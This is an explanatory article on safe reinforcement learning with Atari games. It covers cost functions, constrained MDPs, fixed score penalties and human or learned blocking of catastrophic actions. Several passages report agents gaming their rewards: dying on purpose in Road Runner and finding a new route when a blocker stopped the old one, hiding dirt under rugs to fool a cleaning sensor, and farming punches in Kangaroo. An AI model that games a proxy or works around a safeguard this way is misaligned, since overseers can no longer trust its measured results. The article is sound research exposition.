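# Arcade games as benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning: costs for harmful events, kept separate from the score

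## Arcade games, rewards and costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a number that measures how well it is doing, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total it collects. Video games suit this method because their scores already provide such a number. The games of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, have been a standard choice since 2012, and *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds et al., 2026) still describes them as the field's most-used benchmark.

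Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that must avoid doing damage while they learn or work. To test this in an arcade game, a researcher chooses which events count as harmful, such as a collision or an overheating gun, and writes a program that detects them as the game runs. The program reports each event as a second number, the cost, and leaves the game's scoring unchanged.

### The learning loop in Freeway

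In the Atari game Freeway, the player walks a chicken across a ten-lane road. Each crossing earns one point, and the game stops after a little over two minutes. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back towards the kerb. The player loses time but no points, and the game has no lives.

A learning agent plays the game in a loop that runs many times a second. At each step the game has a *state*, which is everything that determines what can happen next. On this console the state is small, consisting of the contents of the console's memory plus a few registers and timers (Giacobbe and Kroening, *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, 2021). In Freeway, it includes the positions of the chicken and every car, and the time left.

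The agent usually doesn't get the full state of the game. Its *observation* is the picture on the screen, and a single picture shows where a car is but not how fast it is moving. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned several Atari games from the screen alone. To show motion, the network was given the last four frames together. Most later agents do the same. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the practice with the ball in Pong, whose direction can't be seen in a single frame.

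From the observation the agent picks an *action*, which in Freeway means up, down or stay. The game moves on and hands back a *reward*, the change in the score: 1 if the chicken has just reached the far side, otherwise 0. The agent's rule for getting from observation to action is its *policy*. Training changes the policy, and the aim of the change is a higher *return*, the total reward from some step t to the end of the game. Mnih and colleagues write it as

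$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

where r is the reward at each step, T is the last step of the episode (one playthrough) and γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and fifteen decisions a second, a crossing that lies four seconds ahead is worth about 0.55 of a point now. There is an oddity here, which Machado, Bellemare and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). Researchers train agents on the discounted sum and then grade them on the undiscounted one, the plain final score, because agents generally play better when trained that way. Discounting discourages them from putting off scoring.

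Nothing in this loop records that a car has hit the chicken. An agent in training will learn to dodge many cars, since every hit delays the next point, but only to the extent that dodging raises its score.

### What the Arcade Learning Environment provides

Agents play Freeway and the other games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues presented in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). ALE is built on Stella, an open-source emulator of the console, and gives every game the same interface. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in 128 colours, and the console draws it 60 times a second. The joystick has nine positions and one button, which makes 18 discrete actions, though many games need fewer. The console has 128 bytes of memory (*Learning to Play*, 2026). ALE can also save the emulator's complete state and return to it later, so a program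 can try an action, check the result and go back.

ALE extracts very little of what happens inside the game. Giacobbe and Kroening describe it as treating the emulator almost entirely as a black box. It sends in the chosen action and reads the screen and two fixed memory addresses, one for the score and one for the number of lives. The score supplies the reward. Users can also choose to receive all 128 bytes of raw memory instead of the picture, according to the Farama Foundation's *Atari* page, which documents the version of ALE in the common Gymnasium programming interface. But the bytes are unlabeled, so nothing indicates which one holds the height of the chicken.

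The life counter is the closest thing in ALE to a harm signal, but researchers have disagreed about using it. According to Machado and colleagues, the first experiments ended an episode only when the game was over, which made it hard for agents to learn what losing a life meant. The DQN group later ended training episodes at each lost life to teach the agent to avoid losing lives, and other researchers found that this could make play worse. Machado and colleagues advised against ending episodes this way, partly because they wanted agents to use as little game-specific information as possible. The counter also covers only one kind of harm, and it doesn't cover any harm in Freeway.

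Three conventions for running these games affect any count of harmful events.

*Frame skipping* means that the agent chooses an action only on every fourth or fifth frame, and the software repeats that action in between. At a skip of four, the agent makes fifteen decisions a second. Not all papers use a skip of four or five. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports an effective skip of sixteen, because two pieces of software each applied a skip of four. This leaves the agent fewer than four decisions a second to avoid hazards.

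With *sticky actions*, the emulator has a fixed probability at every frame, normally 25 per cent, of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Machado and colleagues introduced them because almost all Atari games are deterministic, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of moves without looking at the screen. They demonstrated this with the Brute, an algorithm that does little more than memorise moves. In Asterix, sticky actions cut the Brute's average score from 6,909 points to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

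Sticky actions also affect safety, for reasons that have little to do with memorising. When an agent tries to stop the chicken at the edge of a lane, a sticky action may keep it walking for another frame or two. Some hits are therefore bad luck, so a sensible measure of a policy's safety has to average over many games.

*Reward clipping* replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. Mnih and colleagues did this so that one set of training parameters would work for games with very different scoring, but they noted that the agent can then no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. Clipping makes no difference in Freeway, where each crossing is already worth 1. In a game that deducts points for mistakes, large and small penalties both become −1. Published scores are normally unclipped, so an agent trained with clipping is evaluated on a somewhat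 different quantity from the one it was trained on.

### Costs and cost limits

A *cost function* assigns a non-negative number to each step of play. The number is positive when something harmful has happened. For Freeway, the obvious cost function gives 1 whenever a car hits the chicken and 0 at every other step, so the total over an episode is the number of hits. A *cost limit*, written d, is the highest expected total cost per episode that the designer will accept. With d = 3, a policy is acceptable if cars hit the chicken at most three times per game on average.

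Put together with the reward, this gives a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical form of the loop described above: states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. The constrained version, for which Gu, Yang and colleagues give the general definition in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit of its own. The task is then to find the policy π that solves

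$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c,i}(\pi) \le d_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m$$

Here J_r(π) is the expected return of the policy π, J_{c,i}(π) is its expected total for the i-th kind of cost, d_i is the limit on that total, and m is the number of kinds of cost. "Expected" means averaged over all the ways a game might go, including the randomness from sticky actions.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the limit works. The crossings in the first row are close to the average of 31.6 that DQN achieved with sticky actions in the tests by Machado and colleagues, but the hits are made up.

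| Policy | Crossings per game | Hits per game | Within d = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk up without pausing | 32 | 12 | No |
| Wait for gaps | 27 | 2 | Yes |
| Stay on the kerb | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the first policy. A limit of 3 on the average number of hits rules that policy out, and waiting for gaps becomes the best choice because it has the higher return of the remaining two. Reducing hits further below the limit brings no benefit, so a policy with 27 crossings and no hits would rank equally with the waiting policy in the table. Raising the limit to 12 makes the first policy the best choice again. If the limit is 0, only staying on the kerb qualifies, unless training finds a policy that crosses without ever being hit.

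Benchmarks differ on a few points that the general definition leaves open, including whether to discount the cost. *CRAX* (2026), a suite of simulated robot tasks by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, discounts both reward and cost in its definition but reports undiscounted totals per episode. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which robot hands play the piano, discounts only the reward. For an arcade game, an undiscounted cost is easier to interpret because the limit is then a number of hits per game.

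How to handle several kinds of harm is another open question. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, a designer might assign costs to both running out of air and colliding with enemies. Gu and colleagues set a separate limit for each cost. *OmniPiano* sets a single limit on the weighted sum of the costs, which is simpler but allows a policy to offset more of one harm with less of another.

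The formula's weakness is that it limits only the expected cost. If the limit in Freeway is one hit per game, a policy that takes no hits in nine games and ten hits in the tenth meets it exactly. In *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli object that a CMDP enforces safety only on average, which they consider often inappropriate where safety is critical. Their method instead limits the probability that a violation ever occurs. Gu and colleagues also list an intermediate version, which requires the total cost to stay under its bound with at least a set probability, for example no more than three hits per game in at least 95% of games. The right choice depends on the harm, since limiting the average is reasonable for wear on a machine but not for fatal accidents.

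### No standard set of costs

ALE has no cost function or cost limit, so every safety benchmark built on it adds its own. *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) reports experiments on both Atari games and Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots with built-in costs. In Safety Gym, the researchers could use the suite's own count of violations and set an expected cost limit of 25. For Atari, they had to write the constraints themselves, and they reduced violations without a specific target.

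As of December 2026, no standard suite of arcade games with costs appears to have come out since then. In its comparison of benchmarks, *CRAX* marks both ALE and Procgen as having no safety component. Procgen is a set of 16 arcade-style games with randomly generated levels that OpenAI published in 2019. The safety suites in the comparison consist of grid worlds, simulated robots, operations research problems and one set of first-person shooter tasks.

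The shooter tasks in *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) are the closest to an arcade suite. They consist of six environments built on the 1993 game Doom, each with its own cost, such as standing on lava or harming a neutral character, and a default limit. *HASARD* criticizes the way researchers have often tested safety by adapting existing environments by hand, which makes results hard to reproduce and tends to leave out documentation and baseline comparisons. Safety research on Atari games is still largely done this way.

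Newer software makes it easier to adapt arcade games, but researchers must still decide which events to count as costs. *JAXtari* rebuilds more than 45 Atari games in code that researchers can edit. They can add a penalty for violent actions such as punching, but this changes the reward. At each step the software returns an observation, the next state, a reward, a flag for the end of the game and a slot for further information, with no separate field for a cost. MASA, a software library from the group behind *RECREG*, has ready-made parts for labelling events, turning the labels into costs and tracking a budget, according to its *Core Concepts* page. However, the only single-agent environment in its 2025 documentation is a version of Pacman.

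Several groups have written their own safety labels for Atari games. The largest set may be Giacobbe and Kroening's, with 43 safety properties across about 30 games; they call their choice of properties "highly subjective". Goodall and Belardinelli wrote their own labels for Seaquest. Other work on safety in Atari relies on the score. *Guardian* (2025) compares several methods for blocking unsafe actions on five games, with the final average score as its primary metric. On Seaquest, its method scored 3,062 points, compared with 1,894 for an agent with no guard, but the higher score could come with either fewer or more harmful events.

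Bellemare and colleagues saw Atari games as good benchmarks partly because outsiders wrote them, with no stake in any particular learning algorithm. Unlike the score, a cost lacks this advantage, because the researcher who reports it has usually also chosen which events it counts.

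## Why harm gets its own signal instead of a score penalty

The simplest way to make a Freeway agent avoid cars would be to deduct points whenever one hits the chicken. The game would still return one number per step, and any algorithm that can learn to raise a score could learn to raise this one. The deduction per harmful event is a *fixed penalty*. If λ stands for its size, the agent maximises

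$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\, J_c(\pi)$$

which is its expected return minus λ times its expected total cost.

A score penalty also needs a cost function, because a program has to detect harmful events before it can deduct points for them. The disagreement is over whether to use the count to lower the score or keep it separate. The standard case for keeping it separate comes from *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the OpenAI paper that introduced Safety Gym.

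### The 2019 argument

Ray and colleagues start from safety engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from circumstances that lead to harm. A safety requirement is therefore usually a statement about hazards, such as "at most two hits per game". A score penalty instead sets how many points the agent loses per hit. To use one, the designer has to convert the requirement into a number of points, and Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can check this conversion before training the agent.

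If the score penalty for harm is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour because the points gained outweigh the penalty, and if it is too severe, the agent may not learn anything. In Freeway, for example, a beginner gets hit on most attempts. If each hit subtracts far more points than a crossing adds, the agent can learn to stay on the kerb long before it learns to cross.

Ray and colleagues also object that a penalty doesn't limit the harm an agent does during training, even if it eventually produces a safe policy. Hitting a simulated chicken does no real harm, but they expected more agents to train directly in the real world, where early mistakes can. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example from Catcher, a simplified Pong with an added speed limit. After 400,000 actions, an agent that was merely penalised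 for speeding played nearly as well as one that software had prevented from speeding, but its total returns over the whole run were about five times worse.

Ray and colleagues conclude that constraints solve both problems as long as the agent also satisfies them while it explores, which is a demanding condition. They acknowledge that a CMDP defines which policies are acceptable but does not specify how an agent can stay among them as it learns, and that standard agents with no model of their environment and no memory of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. The objection about training therefore applies to many constrained algorithms too, so the objection to turning a requirement into a score penalty is stronger.

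### A worked example with three policies

Suppose an agent could settle on any of three policies in an arcade game. Policy A scores 30 points and takes 10 hits, B scores 24 points and takes 2 hits, and C idles, scoring no points and taking no hits. The last three columns give each policy's points minus its penalty for hits, with a different penalty per hit in each column.

| Policy | Score | Hits | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 15 |
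|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 25 | 10 | −120 |
| B | 24 | 2 | 23 | 20 | −6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from B to A adds 6 points and 8 hits, so A is best when the penalty per hit is below 6/8 = 0.75. Moving from C to B adds 24 points and 2 hits, so B is best when the penalty is between 0.75 and 12. Above 12, the agent does best by idling.

A designer who wants at most two hits therefore needs a penalty between 0.75 and 12. That range is wide, but its limits depend on the scores and hits of policies that an agent must first learn. Real games also allow far more than three policies, which narrows the range of penalties that favors any particular one.

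The range of penalties that select B also depends on the scoring. If the game awarded ten times as many points for everything, A, B and C would score 300, 240 and 0 for the same behaviour, and the thresholds would rise to 7.5 and 120. A penalty of 2, which previously selected B, would then select A, which takes ten hits. A limit of two hits selects B under either scoring system. Point scales differ between Atari games by much more than a factor of ten, so a penalty tuned on one game is little guide to the right penalty for another.

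A score penalty also can't single out the best way to play under a limit of five hits per game on average. Of the three policies, the one with the highest penalized score takes 10 hits when the penalty is below 0.75, 2 when it is between 0.75 and 12, and 0 when it is above 12. But an agent that chooses at random before each game, playing A three-eighths of the time and B otherwise, averages exactly 5 hits and 26.25 points, the best average score the limit allows. At a penalty of exactly 0.75, A, B and every mixture of them total 22.5, so the agent has no reason to prefer this mixture to any other. At every other penalty, one of the pure policies has a higher total than the mixture.

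Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that real constrained problems can behave this way. In their example, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in the area between them. With low weights on the two regions, it spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little for the regions. With a high weight on one region, it stays there permanently. If the weights balance exactly, every policy earns the same reward, including the right one. This happens because a problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy without randomness, whereas the best policy under a constraint often has to randomise.

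A designer might not want a mixture, since it still takes ten hits in three games out of eight. But a fixed penalty works even less well when mixtures are ruled out. Suppose a fourth policy, D, scores 26 with 5 hits. Under a limit of five hits, D is the best single policy. It beats A only when the penalty is above 0.8 and beats B only when the penalty is below about 0.67, so no penalty ever selects it. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints across deep learning, describes the general case: when the curve of possible trade-offs dips inward, a fixed penalty skips the policies in the dip.

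They also measured how much work it takes to find a good penalty. Their examples are classifiers rather than game-playing agents, but the search is the same. In the first, a network had to drop at least half of its parameters. Finding a penalty that achieved this took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can do it in one. In the second, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalties spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 per cent or lower, and the other six raised it to 75 or higher. They note that a finer search would probably have found a value that worked. A method that adjusts the penalty during training reached the target with 15 of 20 settings, and with better accuracy (84 per cent, against 74 for the nearest fixed penalty).

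Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit can be checked, and anyone who relaxes it has to do so openly. Lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement just as effectively but looks like routine tuning. In the example, lowering the penalty from 0.8 to 0.7 increases the agent's hits per game from two to ten.

Score penalties can still be appropriate in some cases. If the designer wants to discourage something but has no particular threshold in mind, a penalty may describe the problem better than a limit. The same goes for harms with a known price. If every hit cost £5 in repairs and every crossing earned £10, subtracting the repair costs from the earnings would be correct, and a limit on hits would only reduce profit.

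### Penalties and blocked actions in three Atari games

The most direct test of a large penalty in arcade games is still *Trial without Error*, in which Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents without a single catastrophe. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so they declared one for each of three games:

- In Pong, the paddle must not enter a zone near the bottom of the screen. The normal game has no rule against this.
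- In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the agent must not lose a life on Level 1, which mostly means keeping away from the Coyote.

"Trial without Error" uses catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so that a person watching can step in without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong does not count, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. An agent trained on the score alone caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

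Road Runner's scoring makes the problem worse by rewarding the harmful event. Earlier researchers found that agents learn to die on purpose in this game, because a well-timed death sends the player back through part of Level 1. Until an agent has mastered Level 2, it can score more by replaying that part of Level 1.

In the main method, a researcher watched the agent play a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect. The game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a negative reward. A neural network then learned to imitate the researcher's decisions and did the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

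For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents with a penalty alone. A person blocked these agents' catastrophic actions at first, but after that nothing blocked them, and each catastrophe brought a large negative reward. The penalty exceeded the best return any agent achieved in a full episode by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner. No later success could make up for a catastrophe, so in principle the penalty was large enough.

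The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the ordinary ones, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games. In Pong, the researchers traced this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it has learned about situations it no longer encounters. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience no longer includes it, and further training gradually overwrites what the agent learned. The agent then re-enters the zone, is penalised and learns to avoid it again.

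To check this, they counted how often the blocked Pong agent still tried to enter the zone. With normal training, it made 0.012 attempts per game. Removing the randomness from its choice of actions raised the figure to 0.079, so randomness doesn't seem to explain the attempts. With randomness left on and learning switched off, the figure fell to 0.003, and with both off there were no attempts. In an agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between about one in a billion and 0.3 as training continued.

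Reward clipping also limited the penalty in Space Invaders. The agent was a version of DQN trained with clipping, so however large a penalty the designer sets, the agent receives −1, the same size as the reward for shooting one invader. An agent that hits two invaders for every shot at its own barriers still gains reward overall. In the three-policy example, a penalty of 1 would be enough if points came one at a time, since it lies between 0.75 and 12. But if A scored 42 instead of 30, the designer would need a penalty above 2.25 to make B win, and clipping would rule that out. Other versions of DQN can do without clipping, although Saunders and colleagues warn that deep reinforcement learning doesn't always cope well with rewards that are extreme outliers.

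Blocking worked much better than penalties. The blocked agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, blocking didn't prevent every death, but it cut the rate from 0.005 per frame for the ordinary agent to 0.0001. The researchers saw no sign that blocking slowed learning. If anything, the blocked agents improved faster than the penalised ones, and they earned much more reward.

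The method took a lot of human time, though. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, only one observation in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, and the network needed about 120 such examples, so labeling took roughly four hours. If the agent already avoided the zone most of the time, attempts could be as rare as one in 100,000 observations, and the same work would take 110 days. In Space Invaders, the agent reacted to its first penalties by staying to the left of the left-hand barrier, where it was safe from further ones. This is a mild case of the timidity that Ray and colleagues later warned about. The researchers estimated that they would have had to watch for 70 hours to see the agent shoot at the other barriers, so they started some games with it in the middle or on the right.

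The experiment undermines the idea that a large enough penalty is sufficient, but it doesn't show that constrained training works better than penalties. The blocked agents received penalties too, but they also had a separate component that monitored them continuously. The penalty in Pong failed because the network forgot, and an agent trained to keep its cost under a limit could forget in the same way. The experiment also shows that a separate harm detector can be reused across agents, unlike a penalty mixed into the score. The Pong blocker worked without retraining on agents of different designs, and even on one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

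Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had already described the cycle of forgetting. They trained a second network to predict whether a catastrophe was a few steps away, using a permanent store of dangerous moments so that it couldn't forget them. Its prediction, multiplied by a "fear factor", lowered the value the agent learned to expect. They counted lost lives as catastrophes in Seaquest and Asteroids, and hits by cars in Freeway. The method raised the reward in all three games. It also reduced catastrophes in Asteroids, but their rate stayed about the same in Seaquest, where Lipton and colleagues suspected that the agent had learned to trade catastrophes for points. Intrinsic fear is still a penalty with a fixed weight, and the weight didn't carry over between tasks. They used 40 in a toy problem about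 walking on a hill and 0.5 in the Atari games.

### When the cost function is wrong

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning have an obvious reply to all this. Designers get reward functions wrong, and they can get cost functions wrong as well. If the program that counts hits misses half of them, an agent can stay within its limit and still be dangerous. On this view, constraints are "simply moving the alignment problem around", in the words that Ray and colleagues use to summarise the objection. (Alignment here means getting an agent to behave as its users intend.)

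A cost function doesn't have to be written by hand. Any technique that learns a reward function from human judgements can learn a cost function too, so that research still applies when cost and reward are separate. The blocking network of Saunders and colleagues is close to an example, since it learned what counted as a catastrophe from a person's decisions.

The other answer is that dividing instructions into "do"s and "don't"s may make them easier to learn and reuse. A reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, whereas "do not physically strike a human" applies to both jobs. Ray and colleagues call this a conjecture and offer no experiment to support it. Arcade games are unlikely to provide that support. The Pong blocker carried over from one agent to another, but only within Pong, and a program that finds collisions in Freeway's memory is useless in Seaquest,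 which stores different things in different places. The two answers weaken the objection but don't remove it. A separate cost function can still be wrong, although other people can at least inspect it.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) shows that a cost term can be effective but depends heavily on the designer's foresight. The experiment uses a room of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover it with a rug. Its reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, including those where a rug hides the dirt. The true aim, which the agent never sees, is the number of patches that reach the bin.

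An agent trained on the sensor alone covered two patches and delivered none, ending with a reading of 23, one short of the maximum. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each patch covered, and another 1 if the agent was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. The agent trained with these costs also reached 23, but it covered no patches and delivered two.

The paper calls this method constrained, but it uses a fixed penalty. Osei set the weight at 2.0 and never changed it, and the training includes no limit on cost. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and performance on the true aim fell back towards that of the first agent, so the cost term doesn't account for all of the improvement. The paper's discussion describes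 the final policy as free of abandonment, but its results show a remaining cost of 1, from a patch that the agent picked up and never delivered.

The accounts are the most useful part of the study for anyone designing a benchmark. In this room, the sensor's gain over an episode always equals the number of patches delivered plus the total cost, because each patch that stops looking dirty has been delivered, covered or abandoned. The second agent had a gain of 3, from 2 delivered patches and a cost of 1. The gain alone doesn't show how much real cleaning the agent did, but subtracting the cost does. A hard limit on the cost would guarantee a minimum amount of real cleaning for any given gain, though Osei hasn't tested that version. This works only because Osei knew both ways of cheating before writing the cost function, and a third way of fooling the sensor would have added nothing to the cost.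 Both agents also trained on a single room layout.

### Constraints or several objectives

Multi-objective reinforcement learning also keeps harm separate from the score. It gives the agent several rewards and, instead of adding them up, looks for policies that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. In the example with three policies, where the objectives are more points and fewer hits, A, B and C are all Pareto optimal. The method offers all three, and the user picks the one they prefer.

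Ray and colleagues accept that their case for separating the two signals supports the multi-objective approach as much as their own. They prefer constraints because there is normally a point at which a system is safe enough and reducing the measured hazard further brings no benefit. The cost limit marks that point, and they say the multi-objective approach has no standard equivalent.

A cost limit has equivalents, though they aren't standard. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) examines one in detail. This method ranks the objectives by importance and gives each one except the last a threshold beyond which the user no longer cares about improvement. If hits rank first, with a threshold of two, and the score ranks second, A fails on hits. B and C both meet the threshold and count as equal on hits, so B wins on score, as it does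 under a cost limit of two.

The ranking needs the threshold. Without it, a lower objective only breaks exact ties in a higher one, so ranking hits first would pick C, the agent that never plays. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) deals with this strict version. Its motivating example is Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, some of which take absolute priority over others.

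A cost limit and a thresholded ranking give different answers only when no policy can meet every requirement. If even the most careful player takes one hit per game, a CMDP with a limit of zero has no solution, while under the ranking the policy with the fewest hits still comes first. Tercan and Prabhu show that a ranked problem can be solved as a series of CMDPs, by adding requirements in order of importance until they can no longer all be met. They also found that the usual way to train agents on such rankings, an adaptation of Q-learning, isn't guaranteed to succeed and often performs badly in practice, which is a practical reason to prefer cost limits.

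The two fields have since begun to merge. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that treating safety as one more objective doesn't generally guarantee it, because the result depends on the chosen preferences. They use several objectives for performance and put safety in constraints. With high probability, every policy their algorithm tries during training stays within the limits. Ray and colleagues asked for this property, which a CMDP alone doesn't provide. The guarantee covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and the main version of the algorithm must be given one strictly safe policy (in Freeway, staying on the kerb) and its costs in advance. As in an ordinary CMDP, the limits apply to the expected cost rather than to the cost of each game.

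A benchmark that reports the score and the cost separately doesn't have to settle which of these methods is best, because researchers can use the same results to set a limit on the cost, subtract a penalty or look for Pareto-optimal policies. They can't recover the score and the cost from a combined total. With a penalty of 0.75 per hit, a total of 22.5 could come from A with its ten hits, from B with its two, or from an agent that averages 22.5 points and never gets hit.

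## Which events in a game count as harm

Nothing in an arcade game does real harm, so even with the cost recorded separately from the score, the designer has to decide which events it should count. Some choices make much better tests than others, largely because of how the events affect the score.

### What the event does to the score

A harmful event can end play, cost points, leave the score alone or earn points.

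Losing a life is the easiest event to label, since ALE already reports the number of lives, and Giacobbe and Kroening include it for every game where it applies. But losing a life also ends play or brings the end nearer, and an agent can't score once play ends. An agent trained on the score alone therefore usually has a reason to stay alive, so a cost for lost lives mostly tests how well and how reliably it plays.

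Events that lower the score are similar. In Boxing, every punch the opponent lands takes a point off the player's score, and Giacobbe and Kroening label the game unsafe once the opponent has landed 100 punches, which is a knock-out. The reward already teaches the agent to avoid punches, so a separate cost is useful here only if the designer thinks the game's penalty is too small. For example, an agent wins by 30 points if it lands 90 punches and takes 60, but the designer may consider 60 far too many.

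The forbidden zone in Pong has no effect on the score, so an agent won't learn to stay out just by getting better at the game. If it does stay out, the cost is probably the reason, so the zone is a clean test of whether a training method responds to costs at all. It is of little use for testing whether an agent will give up points for safety, because the agent that Saunders and colleagues blocked from the zone still mastered the game.

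In Kangaroo, harm can earn points. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys, and she earns points for punching monkeys. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that agents tend to learn to hit monkeys on the bottom floor instead of going up, and reach fairly high scores without completing the level. According to Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, a set of modified Atari games, punching can earn more reward than the rescue. If a designer counts each punch as harm, an agent that gets most of its points from punching has to give up points to reduce its cost.

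The cost therefore adds much to the reward's incentives only when a harmful event raises the score or leaves it unchanged. If the event raises the score, the agent has to give up points to avoid it. If it leaves the score unchanged, the agent may not have to give up any points, but the reward provides no reason to avoid the event. When a harmful event lowers the score, the cost mostly duplicates a penalty already in the reward.

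An event's immediate effect on the score can be misleading. Dying in Road Runner loses a life, but it can raise the agent's score by letting it replay an easier level. In one run, an early version of the blocking network stopped the agent's usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way, waiting in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. Conversely, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders loses no points at the time, but it should hurt the agent later because the barriers stop enemy fire. Saunders and colleagues say their agents never became good enough to learn this.

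What matters is how the best safe policy compares with the best policy overall. In the notation used earlier, the price of a cost limit d is

$$\Delta(d) = \max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi:\,J_c(\pi)\le d} J_r(\pi)$$

Obeying a limit on harmful events may lower the score that a perfect player could reach. For the Pong zone, this reduction is probably close to zero, yet an ordinary agent still enters the zone because the reward is the same for safe policies and unsafe ones that score equally well. For most Atari games, the exact reduction is unknown because nobody knows the best policy. Researchers can only estimate it by training agents with and without the limit.

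### Games that report several rewards

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have already split the rewards of some games into parts, and one of the parts is often a harm. A well-known example is Super Mario Bros., in which Mario runs and jumps towards a flag. The standard software for training agents on the game subtracts 15 from a single reward when Mario dies, according to PyPI's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym* page. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the other two parts of that reward as a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for using time.

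The multi-objective version returns five numbers at each step instead of one. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Supermario* page lists them as the distance Mario moved, the time that passed, −25 for dying, +100 for collecting coins, and the points for killing an enemy.

A designer could easily turn the death signal into a cost by replacing −25 with 1, but death would be a weak choice of harm because the episode ends when Mario dies and the agent can't collect any more reward. Killing enemies would be a more interesting choice. The standard reward gives nothing for a kill, while the game's own score awards points. An agent trained on the standard reward would therefore give up little by avoiding kills, while one trained on the score would miss out on points, so the same event can be an easy or a hard test depending on the reward.

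*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019), which introduced these five signals, also tried to infer how much weight the game's score gives each one. The researchers trained an agent to play for any weighting of the signals, then showed it only the score and let it search for the weighting that scored highest. After 100 episodes, it gave distance a weight of 0.37 and time 0.23, leaving 0.40 for deaths, coins and enemies together. These weights are rough, since in a test where only time counted, the same method gave time a weight of 0.22 and death 0.25.

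Other environments follow the same pattern. Farama Foundation's *Available environments* page lists a motorway driving task with separate signals for speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and collisions. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes multi-objective versions of Tetris, Snake and a multiplayer battle game, which the researchers made by reporting the parts of each existing reward separately instead of adding them up. They had to switch on the battle game's penalty for dying, which is off by default in the original software.

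Splitting a reward in this way avoids having to write a detector, but it only recovers harms that the reward already penalizes. It could not produce the forbidden zone in Pong, for example, because that zone is not part of the game's score.

### How far ahead the agent has to look

Events also differ in how early an agent has to act to prevent them. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe *locally avoidable* if the agent can avert it by changing course just before it happens. In Pong, for example, the paddle can still turn back when it is about to enter the forbidden zone.

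Giacobbe and Kroening call a safety property *shallow* if, for every violation, a safe strategy still existed in some state at most 10 frames earlier. Ten frames last a sixth of a second, enough for an agent to make two or three decisions at the usual frame skip of four.

Their main example comes from Assault, a game about shooting down alien ships. The player's gun overheats if it fires too often, and overheating costs a life. A bar on the screen shows the heat. Holding fire is always a safe strategy, even in the last frame before the gun would overheat. (With sticky actions, a careful agent would have to stop a little sooner.)

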